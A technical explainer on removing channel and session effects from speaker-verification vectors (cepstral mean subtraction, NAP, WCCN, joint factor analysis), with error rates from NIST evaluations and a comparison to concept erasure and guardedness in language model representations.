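# Removing channel effects from voice vectors, and what it shows about removing concepts from models

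## Voice vectors, nuisance variation and what "removed" can mean

Speaker recognition identifies people by their voices. In its most common form, speaker verification, a system decides whether two recordings come from the same person. Banks use it on callers, and forensic laboratories use related methods on recorded evidence. The task is difficult because the microphone, phone line, compression scheme and language also affect the recording. Engineers call these effects nuisance variation and have tried to remove them since the 1970s.

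Language model researchers now have a similar problem when they try to remove a property, such as gender, from the vectors inside a model. They call this concept erasure, and they have arrived at much the same algebra. People in both fields write that they have "removed" something, but they use the word for at least five different claims.

### From two recordings to an error rate

A verification system turns each recording, whatever its length, into a speaker embedding, or voice vector, which is a list of numbers, often a few hundred, meant to identify who is speaking. A customer enrols by leaving a first recording. When someone later claims to be that customer, the system turns a new recording of their voice into a second vector and scores how similar the two vectors are. The score today is usually the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they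 are at right angles. The system accepts the claim if the score exceeds a threshold.

A speaker verification system can make two kinds of error: accepting an impostor or rejecting the true speaker. Moving the threshold makes one less frequent and the other more frequent. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the two rates are equal. Researchers measure it by scoring many pairs of recordings whose answers they know, then sweeping the threshold. An EER of 1% means that the system rejects one true speaker in a hundred and accepts one impostor in a hundred. Because this threshold is chosen using the test scores themselves, the EER for one channel doesn't show whether the same threshold would fail on another.

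The EER has fallen sharply on the most familiar test, VoxCeleb1-O, which uses YouTube clips of celebrities. *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* (2026) gives 8.8% for an i-vector system, the leading design of the early 2010s, and 0.8% for ECAPA-TDNN, a neural network from 2020. Shangguan, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *OpenSVBench* that the figure has since reached 0.14%. They also tested 18 public systems on harder material. The average EER was between 15.5% and 17.6% for recordings that differ in device or channel, and in the same range for very short, distant and overlapping speech. They warn that these groups do not isolate causes, because differences in channel, language and style occur together in public recordings.

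Telephone speech remains hard too. In *Analysis of ABC Frontend Audio Systems for the NIST-SRE24*, Barahona, Silnova and colleagues (2025) compared six systems on an evaluation run by the US standards agency NIST, which mixed phone calls and audio from video. The EERs ran from 7.6% to 14.4%, though the trials also crossed languages and used some short clips. Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *ReDimNet2+*. They passed clean test recordings through 26 simulated codecs, filters and other distortions, then pooled all the scores so that one threshold applied to every condition. Their best model's EER rose from 0.35% on the clean recordings to 1.99% on the pooled scores.

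### How a telephone can outweigh a speaker

Suppose voice vectors have only three coordinates, where the first two depend on the speaker and the third on the telephone. Ana's first two coordinates are (4, 3) and Ben's are (3, 4). The third is 0 on a landline and 5 on a mobile.

| Pair of recordings | Cosine, all three coordinates | Cosine, third coordinate deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Ana on landline, Ana on mobile | 0.71 | 1.00 |
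| Ana on landline, Ben on landline | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Ana on mobile, Ben on mobile | 0.98 | 0.96 |

Changing Ana's phone moves her vector by 5, while replacing Ana with Ben on the same phone moves it by only 1.4. Any threshold low enough to accept Ana on her mobile also accepts Ben on her landline. Deleting the third coordinate allows a threshold of 0.98 to separate the two speakers. Nuisance attribute projection (NAP) removes directions in the same way on a larger scale, but has to estimate them from data.

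Real telephones behaved much like this in the 1990s, when some handsets had carbon-button microphones and others had electret ones. In *Handset-Dependent Background Models for Robust Text-Independent Speaker Recognition* (1997), Heck and Weintraub sorted male speakers' trials from a NIST evaluation by handset and found that changing the type of microphone affected the error rate much more than changing the telephone line. With 30 seconds of test speech, the EER was 6.0% when callers used the same telephone number as at enrolment, 5.4% when they used a different number but the same type of microphone, and 25.9% when the type of microphone changed.

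Heck and Weintraub's system used likelihood scores, not voice vectors, but the scores overlap as the toy example predicts. True speakers averaged 1.40 on a matching handset type and 0.20 on the other type. Impostors on a matching type averaged −0.29. The last two averages differ by about 0.5, roughly one standard deviation of either group. Heck and Weintraub also looked up the most similar other speaker for each enrolled speaker, and it was always someone recorded on the same type of handset.

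### Two covariances

Engineers need a way to find the telephone's direction when nobody has labelled it. They start from many recordings of each of many speakers. Write v for a vector, mₛ for the mean of speaker s's vectors and m for the mean of all of them. Then:

- within-speaker covariance = the average over recordings of (v − mₛ)(v − mₛ)ᵀ
- between-speaker covariance = the average over recordings of (mₛ − m)(mₛ − m)ᵀ

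Within-speaker covariance describes how one person's vectors scatter, and between-speaker covariance how the average vectors of different people vary. The two add up to the total covariance. For the four vectors above, the within-speaker variance is 6.25 along the telephone coordinate and zero in every other direction. The between-speaker variance is 0.5, along the line from Ana to Ben. In *The Voiceprint Fallacy*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the ratio of the two variances as their test of a useful feature, which should vary much more between speakers than within one under the conditions that matter.

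In real data, the within-speaker covariance has many eigenvectors, and NAP deletes the ones with the largest variance. But the covariance estimate doesn't separate channel effects from other nuisances. Stolcke, Kajarekar and colleagues (2007), in *Speaker Recognition with Session Variability Normalization Based on MLLR Adaptation Transforms*, define the target for removal as the average variation between one speaker's conversations, which includes emotional state, speaking style and choice of sounds as well as channel. They needed speakers with at least eight conversations each, and found about 625 in one collection and 310 in another.

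The choice of recordings matters as much as the formula. If all of Ana's and Ben's recordings came from landlines, the within-speaker covariance would be zero and would not reveal the telephone's direction. The same problem arises when each device is measured separately. *A Principle Solution for Enroll-Test Mismatch in Speaker Recognition* (2020) compares the variances of test speech from different devices and finds that the between-speaker variances are similar and the within-speaker variances differ only marginally. Because these variances are measured around each device's own centre, they don't show how far apart the centres are.

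### Probes

To test whether a vector contains a particular property, researchers train a probe, a classifier that predicts the property from the representation. They collect vectors whose channels they know, fit the probe on some and test it on the rest. If it beats a constant guess that ignores the vector, the vectors contain channel information. Failure is weaker evidence, because it rules out only that kind of probe with that much training data. After cleaning the vectors, researchers should train a new probe on them from scratch, because the old one may fail merely because the information has moved within the vector.

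Voice vectors can verify speakers well even when probes can recover other information from them. Yang and colleagues review experiments on x-vectors, which come from a hidden layer of a network trained to tell speakers apart. The x-vectors verified speakers effectively, but probes could still recover the words spoken, the channel, the length of the recording and even the artificial distortions used in training.

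### Five claims in one word

| Claim | What it asserts, with the channel as the nuisance |
|---|---|
| Task robustness | Verification errors no longer rise when the channel changes |
| Linear guardedness | No linear predictor of the channel, scored by a convex loss, beats a constant guess |
| Guardedness against a stated class | No predictor in some larger, named class does either, for example quadratic functions or networks of a given size |
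| Zero mutual information | The vector is statistically independent of the channel |
| Irrecoverability | No later computation or retraining gets the channel back |

*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) introduced the idea of guardedness relative to a family of classifiers. The table uses the convex-loss version from *LEACE* (2023), the paper that introduced least-squares concept erasure. A convex loss is a penalty whose graph never curves downward. Logistic loss and squared error are convex, but a count of mistakes is not. Mutual information is the average amount, in bits, by which seeing the vector reduces uncertainty about the channel. It is zero exactly when every channel produces the same distribution of vectors.

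Four of the claims can be ordered from strongest to weakest, with each implying the next but not the reverse. Irrecoverability implies zero mutual information, because any dependence would allow a better guess given unlimited computation. Zero mutual information implies guardedness against every class of predictor, and guardedness against a class that contains the linear predictors implies linear guardedness. Task robustness implies none of these four claims, and zero mutual information does not guarantee it.

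### Equal means, unequal spread

Suppose a clean-up has equalised the means of two channels along some direction, leaving one number per recording. Half the recordings come from each channel. Both channels' values have bell-shaped distributions centred on zero, with standard deviation 1 for channel A and 3 for channel B.

A linear probe outputs b + wx, and *LEACE* proves that no such probe can beat a constant guess here. For a convex loss, Jensen's inequality implies that the average loss over a channel's recordings is at least the loss at that channel's average output. Both channels have mean zero, so both average outputs equal b, and always outputting b does at least as well as the probe. Under logistic loss, the best probe sets w to zero and gives every recording a 50% chance of being from channel B.

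The theorem applies only to convex losses, and a count of mistakes is not convex, so a linear rule can still beat chance when it is scored by accuracy. A rule that assigns every recording above 1.57 to channel B and the rest to channel A is right for 94% of A's recordings and 30% of B's, or about 62% overall, which is the best that any single threshold can do. Whether a linear probe is "at chance" therefore depends on how it was trained and scored.

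A two-sided rule does better. Channel B is the more likely source where its density is higher. The log-odds in its favour are (4/9)x² − ln 3, which is positive when |x| exceeds 1.57. Assigning recordings in both tails to B and the rest to A is correct for 88% of A's recordings and 60% of B's, about 74% overall, and no rule can do better. By Fano's inequality, an error rate of 26% means the mutual information is at least 0.17 bits, out of the one bit needed to identify the channel with certainty.

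The log-odds are a linear function of x², so a probe with access to squares can use all the information x carries about the concept. The data can therefore be guarded against linear probes but completely unguarded against quadratic ones. Equalising the variances as well would remove the remaining information if the distributions are bell curves. Other distributions can share a mean and a variance and still differ in skew, which a cubic probe could detect.

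### What later computation can recover

Let somebody compute Y from the vector X, with no other access to the channel Z. The data-processing inequality states that

I(Y; Z) ≤ I(X; Z),

where I is mutual information. The proof is short. Once X is in hand, Y adds nothing about Z, so the pair (X, Y) is exactly as informative as X alone, and a pair cannot be less informative than one of its members. If X has zero mutual information with the channel, everything computed from X alone does too.

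If the map is invertible, X can be computed back from Y, so the inequality holds in both directions and the two quantities are equal. In the example of Ana's phones, if we divide the third coordinate by 100 instead of deleting it, the cosines between landline and mobile are the same to two decimals as after deletion, and the threshold of 0.98 works. But no information is lost, because multiplying that coordinate by 100 restores the original vectors, and a linear probe only needs a weight 100 times larger. Within-class covariance normalisation (WCCN), which rescales nuisance directions without deleting them, is also invertible whenever it has full rank.

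The inequality limits how much information survives, but not how easy it is to read. Squaring the numbers from the unequal-variance example gives averages of 1 for channel A and 9 for channel B, so a linear probe can tell the channels apart. A network that receives linearly guarded vectors can therefore make the channel linearly readable again one layer later.

An ordinary three-way classifier can do it too, if it computes the linear scores −x − 1.57, 0 and x − 1.57 and picks the largest. Its answer is in effect "left tail", "middle" or "right tail", and a second classifier that maps both tails to channel B recovers the 74% rule. Ravfogel and colleagues prove more generally that, under certain assumptions, a two-way classifier's predictions cannot leak a linearly guarded concept, but predictions over many classes can leak it completely.

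At the other extreme, a vector can contain information that is impractical to extract. *LEACE* raises the possibility that a vector might contain a property in encrypted form. The mutual information between the vector and the property would then be positive, but no feasible probe could find the property. So even if every feasible probe fails, this does not prove that the two are independent.

Channel effects can also remain when voice vectors have zero mutual information with the channel. Suppose that each recording gives one number, that speakers are spread symmetrically around zero, and that channel B reverses the sign. A value of +2 is then equally likely from either channel, so the number alone contains no information about the channel. But a speaker who enrols at +2 over channel A gets −2 over channel B, and the system rejects the true speaker. Anyone who has the enrolment recording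 can also identify the channel from the flipped sign.

Verification needs the vector to be independent of the channel among recordings of the same speaker. This differs from requiring zero mutual information between the vector and the channel across all recordings, and the two conditions can conflict. If some speakers use only one phone, knowing the speaker already gives a clue to the channel, so a vector with zero mutual information would have to lose part of the speaker's identity. A vector that is the same for everybody satisfies every form of guardedness, but its EER is 50%, which is no better than chance.

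For someone who sees only the cleaned vector, zero mutual information with the channel is equivalent to the channel being irrecoverable. In practice, people often also have a second recording, the original audio, or the weights of the encoder (the network that computed the vectors). Deleting a coordinate from stored vectors does not change the encoder, so anyone who can run it on the original audio can recover the coordinate. If the deletion is built into the encoder's last layer but the earlier layers still compute the channel, someone who can train a new last layer on top of them can still recover it.

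## Projecting out the channel, 1974 to 2008

Engineers could cancel part of the telephone's effect decades before they had voice vectors. In 1974, Bishnu Atal of Bell Laboratories described a method now called cepstral mean subtraction, and in 1981 Sadaoki Furui used it to verify speakers over telephone lines. The method deletes one direction, which engineers can derive from the physics of a phone line. Thirty years after Atal's work, nuisance attribute projection (NAP) estimated dozens of directions from recordings and deleted them.

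### Subtracting the average cepstrum

A speech system cuts a recording into overlapping frames, typically 20 to 25 milliseconds long and starting 10 milliseconds apart. For each frame it computes the spectrum, takes its logarithm and applies a cosine transform. The first dozen or so coefficients form the cepstrum, which describes the broad shape of the spectrum and so reflects the shape of the speaker's mouth and throat.

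A phone line that stays the same throughout a call acts as a fixed filter. It multiplies the amplitude at each frequency f by a constant |H(f)|. If X is the speech at the mouth and Y is the recording, then in frame t

|Yₜ(f)| = |H(f)| · |Xₜ(f)|,

as long as the filter's response is short compared with the frame. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the cosine transform is linear, so the cepstra satisfy

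yₜ = xₜ + h,

where h is the same in every frame. Averaging over the recording gives ȳ = x̄ + h, and subtracting the average leaves yₜ − ȳ = xₜ − x̄. The line has cancelled out.

Suppose one coefficient has the values 1, 2 and 6 in three frames, and the line adds 4. The recorded values are 5, 6 and 10, and subtracting their average, 7, leaves −2, −1 and 3. Subtracting the original speech's average, 3, from the original values gives the same result, so the line's effect is gone. But another speaker with the values 11, 12 and 16 also ends up with −2, −1 and 3. The average x̄ of the original speech includes the typical shape of the speaker's spectrum, and the subtraction removes it along with the line's effect, h. One recording gives only the sum x̄ + h, so engineers need several recordings of each speaker to separate the two.

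Cepstral mean subtraction is already an orthogonal projection. If a vector holds one coefficient's values over T frames, subtracting the average multiplies it by I − (1/T)11ᵀ, where 1 is a column of T ones. This removes the component that is the same in every frame. Unlike a fixed filter, background noise and the distortion in a carbon-button microphone shift the cepstrum by amounts that depend on the sound being spoken, so much of their effect remains after the subtraction.

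### Supervectors

To handle shifts that differ between sounds, researchers needed one vector for the whole recording that kept the sounds apart. They started with a universal background model, a mixture of 512 or more bell curves fitted to the cepstra of many speakers. Each curve covers a region of similar sounds. For each new recording, the system moves the centres of the curves towards the recording's frames, then stacks the centres into a supervector. With 512 curves and 39 numbers per frame, the supervector has 19,968 coordinates.

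*Support vector machines using GMM supervectors for speaker verification* (2006) examined supervectors as input to a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two groups of examples by the widest possible margin. The system trains one SVM per enrolled speaker, often using a single vector from that speaker and thousands from background speakers. The score for a test vector v is wᵀv + b. Before training, the system scales each centre by the weight and spread of its curve. Karam and Campbell (2007) explain in *A New Kernel for SVM MLLR based Speaker Recognition* that, with this scaling, half the squared distance between two supervectors is an upper bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

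Vesnicer and Mihelič (2008), in *The Likelihood Ratio Decision Criterion for Nuisance Attribute Projection in GMM*, argue that the channel should add to a supervector much as it adds to a cepstrum. If the channel adds a random amount to each frame, independent of the speech, and both follow mixtures of bell curves, then their sum also follows a mixture, and each of its centres is a speech centre plus a channel centre. This suggests writing a supervector as the sum of the background model, a speaker part and a channel part. Vesnicer and Mihelič acknowledge that nobody had presented explicit evidence for this linear split, although most of the successful methods relied on it.

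### Nuisance attribute projection

Solomonoff, Quillen and Campbell (2004), in *Channel compensation for SVM speaker recognition*, introduced NAP, and Solomonoff, Campbell and Boardman developed it further in 2005. They look for a projection that brings together pairs of recordings that differ only in nuisances. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the training vectors, and let Wᵢⱼ be a weight saying how much recordings i and j ought to coincide. Let R be a matrix with k orthonormal columns, the directions to delete. NAP sets P = I − RRᵀ and chooses R to minimise

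Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ ‖P(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖².

By Pythagoras, the squared length of a difference d after projection is ‖d‖² − ‖Rᵀd‖². The first term doesn't depend on R, so minimising the sum means maximising Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ ‖Rᵀ(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖². This equals the trace of RᵀMR, where

M = Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ (xᵢ − xⱼ)(xᵢ − xⱼ)ᵀ.

The trace is largest when the columns of R are the k eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues, where k is the corank of the projection.

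The weights determine which direction NAP removes. If engineers know which handset each recording came from, they can set Wᵢⱼ to 1 for pairs from different channels and to 0 for all others. But most such pairs also come from different speakers. For Ana and Ben's four recordings, counting each pair once, M has an eigenvalue of 100 along the telephone coordinate and 4 along the line from Ana to Ben, so NAP removes the telephone coordinate. If the mobile shifted that coordinate by 0.9 instead of 5, its eigenvalue would be 3.24, and NAP would remove the difference between Ana and Ben.

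The later version needs only speaker labels, so nobody has to list the possible channels or detect which one a caller is using. It gives weight to pairs of recordings from the same speaker, conveniently 1/nₛ for a speaker with nₛ recordings. M is then proportional to the within-speaker covariance, and NAP deletes the covariance's leading eigenvectors. For Ana and Ben, the eigenvalue along the line between them is zero, so NAP finds the telephone's shift however small it is. But NAP also deletes any other large variation within a speaker.

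Brümmer, Burget and colleagues, in *Fusion of heterogeneous speaker recognition systems in the STBU submission*, describe how four institutions applied this version in NIST's 2006 evaluation. They took about 310 speakers, most with ten or more recordings, and subtracted each speaker's mean from that speaker's supervectors. They pooled the differences in a matrix D and found the leading eigenvectors of DDᵀ. That matrix has up to 20,000 rows and columns, so they computed the eigenvectors of the much smaller DᵀD and multiplied them by D. After making the results orthonormal, they stored them as a matrix E and replaced each vector v with

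v′ = v − E(Eᵀv).

They typically deleted 40 directions from supervectors with between 12,000 and 20,000 coordinates.

Projecting twice is the same as projecting once, because P² = P. P is also symmetric, so (Pa)ᵀ(Pb) = (Pa)ᵀb for any vectors a and b. Once the training vectors are projected, w lies entirely in the remaining directions, and the deleted part of a test vector doesn't affect the score. Karam and Campbell therefore left their test vectors unprojected. In their system, NAP changed which directions affected the score, but a probe on the test vectors would have detected the channel as well as before.

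### Within-class covariance normalisation

Within-class covariance normalisation (WCCN) shrinks nuisance directions and keeps them. Write S for the within-speaker covariance and suppose two speakers' means differ by d. A linear score with weights w separates the means by wᵀd, while changes of session spread each speaker's scores with variance wᵀSw. The ratio (wᵀd)²/(wᵀSw) is largest when w is proportional to S⁻¹d. This suggests comparing two vectors a and b by

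k(a, b) = aᵀS⁻¹b

instead of aᵀb. Stolcke and colleagues note that the method also follows from choosing the comparison that minimises an upper bound on classification error.

Multiplying every vector by S^(−1/2) and then taking the ordinary dot product gives the same comparison. The multiplication scales each eigenvector of S by 1/√λ, where λ is the within-speaker variance along it, so every direction ends up with a within-speaker variance of 1. If S has full rank, every λ is positive and no factor is zero, so multiplying by S^(1/2) restores the original vectors.

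Full-rank WCCN also gives the same scores whatever units the coordinates use. If an engineer first applies any invertible matrix T to the data, S becomes TSTᵀ, and (Ta)ᵀ(TSTᵀ)⁻¹(Tb) still equals aᵀS⁻¹b. NAP lacks this property because it ranks directions by variance, so multiplying one coordinate by 10 can change which directions it deletes.

The covariance S of supervectors rarely has full rank. Stolcke and colleagues had about 20,000 coordinates and between 3,000 and 6,000 conversations, and S has fewer nonzero eigenvalues than there are conversations, so S⁻¹ doesn't exist. Hatch, Kajarekar and Stolcke (2006), in *Within-Class Covariance Normalization for SVM-based Speaker Recognition*, solved this by splitting the space into a low-dimensional part, where they applied WCCN, and its complement. Stolcke and colleagues multiplied the complement by a constant, which they set to about 0.7, and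 then rejoined the two parts. They treat NAP and WCCN as two ways of weighting the same eigenvectors. NAP gives the leading eigenvectors a weight of 0 and the rest a weight of 1. If no weight is zero, the resulting transform is invertible even though S is not.

### One covariance matrix, both methods

Suppose the within-speaker covariance is

S = [5 4; 4 5],

where the semicolon separates the rows. Its eigenvalues are 9, along the direction (1, 1), and 1, along (1, −1). Deleting one direction with NAP gives P = [½ −½; −½ ½], while WCCN multiplies by S^(−1/2) = [⅔ −⅓; −⅓ ⅔]. Carla makes two recordings in different sessions, and Dan makes one.

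| | Original | After NAP | After WCCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-speaker variance along (1, 1) | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Within-speaker variance along (1, −1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Carla, first recording | (4, 2) | (1, −1) | (2, 0) |
| Carla, second recording | (7, 5) | (1, −1) | (3, 1) |
| Dan | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |

NAP makes Carla's two recordings identical, but it also makes them identical to Dan's, because Carla and Dan differ only along the deleted direction. Nothing computed from the projected vectors can tell the two speakers apart. WCCN shrinks both the gap between Carla's recordings and the gap between her first recording and Dan's to a third of their original size. Multiplying by S^(1/2) = [2 1; 1 2] reverses this, taking (3, 1) back to (7, 5).

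### Gains on the NIST evaluations

Each trial in the core test of the 2005 and 2006 NIST evaluations compares one side of a five-minute phone conversation with one side of another. Karam and Campbell ran the 2006 test, with 3,612 true trials and 47,836 impostor trials in several languages. They estimated the NAP directions from the older Switchboard collection and chose the corank on the 2005 data. Besides the usual supervectors, they tried vectors based on a single linear map, plus an offset, that shifts all the centres of the background model.

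| Vector and scaling | Corank | EER without NAP | EER with NAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervector, centres moved separately | 130 | 7.24% | 6.29% |
| Supervector, centres moved by one shared map | 16 | 9.46% | 8.92% |
| Coefficients of the shared map, approximate supervector scaling | 32 | 11.43% | 11.43% |
| Coefficients, unscaled | 64 | 12.38% | 11.45% |
| Coefficients, replaced by ranks | 8 | 13.19% | 13.61% |
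| Coefficients, standardised | 160 | 14.95% | 13.23% |

On average, NAP cut the EER by about 6% in relative terms. The last four rows use the same coefficients with different scalings, yet the best corank on the 2005 data ranged from 8 to 160, as expected of a method that depends on units. With this many true trials, an EER near 7% has a sampling error of about 0.4 percentage points, so the apparent harm to the ranked coefficients could be due to chance. Karam and Campbell had already normalised the mean and variance of their cepstra, so the gains come from variation that mean subtraction had not removed.

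Vesnicer and Mihelič found larger gains on the 2005 test, which had 2,771 true trials and 28,647 impostor trials. Deleting 40 directions, estimated from 305 speakers with at least eight sessions each, lowered the EER of their SVM system from 7.5% to 6.1%. They also built a system that scored trials by likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the speaker's model fits the test speech than the background model does. Because the test speech would still contain its own channel, deleting the channel part from the speaker's model would not have helped much. They instead replaced the channel part of the enrolment supervector with that of the test recording, which lowered the EER from 9.9% to 6.4%.

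Brümmer and colleagues saw the same difference between the two kinds of system in 2006, and both groups explain it the same way. The background vectors vary widely with the channel, and an SVM trained against thousands of them already tends to put little weight on the directions in which they vary, so some of the compensation has happened before NAP is applied. Brümmer and colleagues also found that NAP, or a similar correction to the speaker's model, probably made unnecessary an older technique that sorted recordings into as many as 16 channel types and corrected each type separately.

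These three groups showed that channels caused fewer verification errors, but none trained a probe to predict the channel from the projected vectors, so linear guardedness remained untested. NAP may not have achieved it, because it ranks directions by variance. A small but consistent channel difference can lie outside the deleted directions, and a linear probe with enough data would find it.

The number of directions to delete also depends on what the vector contains. Stolcke and colleagues compared ordinary supervectors with vectors made from the coefficients that a speech recogniser uses to adapt to a speaker. The recogniser produces an approximate transcript of the speech, so these coefficients vary less with the choice of words. On English trials from 2006, NAP reduced the supervector system's EER from 5.56% to 4.21% by deleting 128 directions. It reduced the recogniser-based system's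 EER from 4.31% to 3.61% by deleting only 15.

### Which recordings define the nuisance

Stolcke and colleagues then varied the data. They took the background speakers either from two older collections, Switchboard and Fisher, or from NIST's 2004 evaluation, which belongs to the same collection as the 2005 and 2006 tests. Independently of that choice, they estimated the within-speaker covariance from either Switchboard or the 2004 data. They tuned both methods on the 2005 test and used the same settings on the 2006 test. All the figures are EERs for the recogniser-based vectors.

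| Background speakers | Data for the covariance | NAP, 2005 | WCCN, 2005 | NAP, 2006 | WCCN, 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard and Fisher | No compensation | 5.87% | 5.87% | 4.64% | 4.64% |
| Switchboard and Fisher | Switchboard | 5.91% | 5.07% | 4.42% | 4.31% |
| Switchboard and Fisher | NIST 2004 | 5.47% | 5.06% | 4.00% | 4.48% |
| NIST 2004 | No compensation | 6.19% | 6.19% | 4.31% | 4.31% |
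| NIST 2004 | Switchboard | 5.74% | 5.22% | 3.83% | 3.78% |
| NIST 2004 | NIST 2004 | 5.66% | 5.10% | 3.61% | 3.60% |

The Switchboard data had about twice as many suitable speakers as the 2004 data, but NAP did better with the 2004 data in every comparison. With Switchboard for both purposes, plus Fisher in the background set, its EER on the 2005 test didn't improve. The nuisances evidently differ somewhat between collections, and using more speakers from a mismatched collection doesn't make up for the difference.

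WCCN was clearly better on the 2005 test, where the researchers had tuned it, but its advantage mostly disappeared in 2006. The combination that gave WCCN its lowest EER in 2005 gave its highest in 2006. Stolcke and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since WCCN has more parameters to set, and suggest that the larger share of non-native speakers in 2006 may have contributed. In an earlier comparison from the same laboratory, *NAP and WCCN* (2007), Kajarekar and Stolcke concluded that WCCN is more sensitive to the choice of background speakers, and NAP to the data used to estimate the covariance.

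McLaren, Vogt and colleagues (2007), in *A comparison of session variability compensation techniques for SVM-based speaker recognition*, combined NAP with a method that models session effects while it fits the supervector. The combination did better than either method alone on the 2005 and 2006 data. This may be because each method misses some session variation that the other catches, but combining two systems often helps for other reasons too.

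### Sparing the speaker

The problem behind Dan's collision with Carla also occurs in real data. Vogt, Kajarekar and Sridharan pointed out in 2008 that the directions NAP deletes also contain considerable speaker information. *Analysis of Subspace Within-Class Covariance Normalization for SVM-based Speaker Verification*, by Lu, Dong and colleagues, describes their remedy, discriminant NAP, as looking for directions with high variance within speakers and low variance between them. Suppose one direction has a within-speaker variance of 9 and a between-speaker variance of 6, and another has 4 and 0.1. NAP deletes the first direction because its within-speaker variance is larger. Discriminant NAP deletes the second because its ratio of within-speaker to between-speaker variance is 40, compared with 1.5 for the first.

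The between-speaker variance is hard to estimate. The means of a few hundred speakers span only a small part of a space with 20,000 dimensions. In most directions the estimate is zero, so we can't use the ratio to distinguish a true nuisance from a direction in which these speakers happen not to differ.

Lu and colleagues changed WCCN to try to preserve speaker information. Their subspace WCCN keeps the leading eigenvectors of the total covariance and rescales them so that the total variance is 1 in every direction. A direction with within-speaker variance u then has between-speaker variance 1 − u. Dividing by √u enlarges the directions in which speakers differ most relative to how much each speaker varies. Rescaling the total variance can't help by itself, because WCCN gives the same comparison after any invertible change of coordinates. Any advantage has to come from which directions the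 method keeps and how it weights the rest.

They tested it on the male speakers in the 2006 evaluation, with 1,570 true trials and 20,561 impostor trials. For vectors with 1,482 coordinates and a covariance estimated from 1,790 sessions, subspace WCCN had error rates more than 15% lower, in relative terms, than either NAP or ordinary WCCN. For supervectors with 26,112 coordinates and 4,603 sessions, it was only slightly better than ordinary WCCN. The EER was 6.30% without compensation, 5.54% with NAP, 5.10% with ordinary WCCN and 5.03% with the subspace version. Lu and colleagues explain that session variation dominates the total covariance in that many dimensions, so its leading eigenvectors are nearly the same as those of the within-speaker covariance. They expected more speakers to help but noted that such recordings are expensive. The i-vectors that soon replaced supervectors eased the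 problem because they had only a few hundred coordinates.

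## Joint factor analysis and i-vectors, 2004 to 2011

NAP and WCCN start from finished supervectors and reduce the directions in which recordings of the same speaker vary. From 2004, Patrick Kenny and colleagues at CRIM, a research institute in Montreal, instead tried to split each recording into a speaker part and a channel part. Their model, joint factor analysis (JFA), became the leading method in NIST's evaluations. In 2009 Najim Dehak, who worked with Kenny, tried to verify speakers from the channel part alone and got an error rate far lower than guessing would give.

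### Four terms

JFA writes a recording's supervector as

M = m + Vy + Ux + Dz.

- m is the supervector of the universal background model, the same for every recording.
- Vy is the main speaker term. The columns of V, called eigenvoices, are directions in which speakers differ, and the speaker factors y give a speaker's position along each.
- Ux is the channel term. The columns of U, called eigenchannels, are directions in which recordings of one speaker differ, and the channel factors x give a recording's position along each.
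- Dz is a second speaker term. D is diagonal and z has as many entries as the supervector, so each coordinate can move separately to fit what the eigenvoices miss.

The entries of y, x and z are independent standard normal variables. The speaker part m + Vy + Dz therefore has covariance VVᵀ + D², and the channel part has covariance UUᵀ. Dehak's supervectors had 122,880 coordinates (60 for each of 2,048 curves), and the model represented them mainly with 300 speaker factors and 100 channel factors.

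Of the two speaker terms, Vy needs less enrolment speech than Dz. Dz can move only the curves whose sounds occur in the enrolment recording, while Vy moves all of them, because each eigenvoice describes how the curves shift together from one speaker to another. In *The Role of Speaker Factors in the NIST Extended Data Task*, Kenny, Dehak and colleagues (2008) varied the number of speaker factors on the 2006 evaluation. With two or three minutes of enrolment speech, the EER on English trials was 4.6% using Dz alone, 4.1% after adding 100 speaker factors and 3.5% with 300. Dz became useful only when speakers had 15 to 20 minutes of enrolment speech.

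### Training the matrices and discounting the channel

Engineers fit V first. They pool all of each speaker's recordings, so that the channels roughly average out, and adjust V step by step to make the pooled data as likely as possible. They can then fit D to what V leaves unexplained, preferably on other recordings. To fit U, they subtract each speaker's estimated supervector from that speaker's recordings and model the remainder. The remainder is the within-speaker variation that NAP and WCCN use, so U includes channel effects along with anything else that changes between sessions. If a speaker always calls from the same handset, pooling the calls leaves the handset's effect in the speaker part.

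At enrolment, the system estimates all the factors, keeps m + Vy + Dz as the speaker's model and discards Ux. The test recording has its own unknown channel factors. The system averages the likelihood over every value they might take:

P(recording | s) = ∫ P(recording | s, x) N(x; 0, I) dx,

where s is the speaker's model and N(x; 0, I) is the standard normal density. It then compares the result with the likelihood under the background model. Faster versions estimate x once and subtract Ux.

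The averaging reduces the penalty for differences along the eigenchannels. In the earlier example, changing Ana's phone moved her vector by 5, while replacing her with Ben moved it by √2. Suppose each coordinate has a measurement error with variance 1. Without a channel term, a difference d lowers the log-likelihood by d²/2, which is 12.5 for the phone and 1 for Ben. If the model also allows a channel variance of 24 along the telephone coordinate, the total variance there is 25, and the phone change lowers the log-likelihood by only 5²/(2 × 25), or 0.5. Ana on a new phone now fits her own model better than Ben does. The telephone coordinate still counts, with a weight of 1/25, whereas NAP would correspond to an infinite channel variance and a weight of zero.

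The raw scores needed further correction, so Kenny and colleagues used zt-norm, which shifts and rescales scores so that impostors' scores have a similar average and spread for every enrolled speaker and test recording. On English trials with female speakers, zt-norm lowered the EER to 4.1%, from 6.3% for the better of two uncorrected versions.

### Verifying speakers from the channel factors

If the channel factors contained only channel information, and the channel were unrelated to the speaker, a system that used only those factors should have an EER of 50%. Dehak tested this on the English telephone trials of female speakers in NIST's 2006 core test. The JFA model had 300 speaker factors, 100 channel factors and no Dz term. Dehak trained an SVM for each enrolled speaker on the channel factors alone, using cosine similarity.

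The EER was about 20%. Dehak then ran a second SVM on the speaker factors, with WCCN, and combined the two scores using weights from a logistic regression on the 2006 scores. Only the 2008 evaluation was therefore a fair test of the combination.

| System, English trials of female speakers | EER, 2006 | EER, 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Channel factors alone | 20.66% | 25.7% |
| Speaker factors with WCCN | 1.74% | 4.21% |
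| Both scores combined | 1.74% | 3.95% |
| Ordinary JFA scoring | 1.74% | 3.68% |

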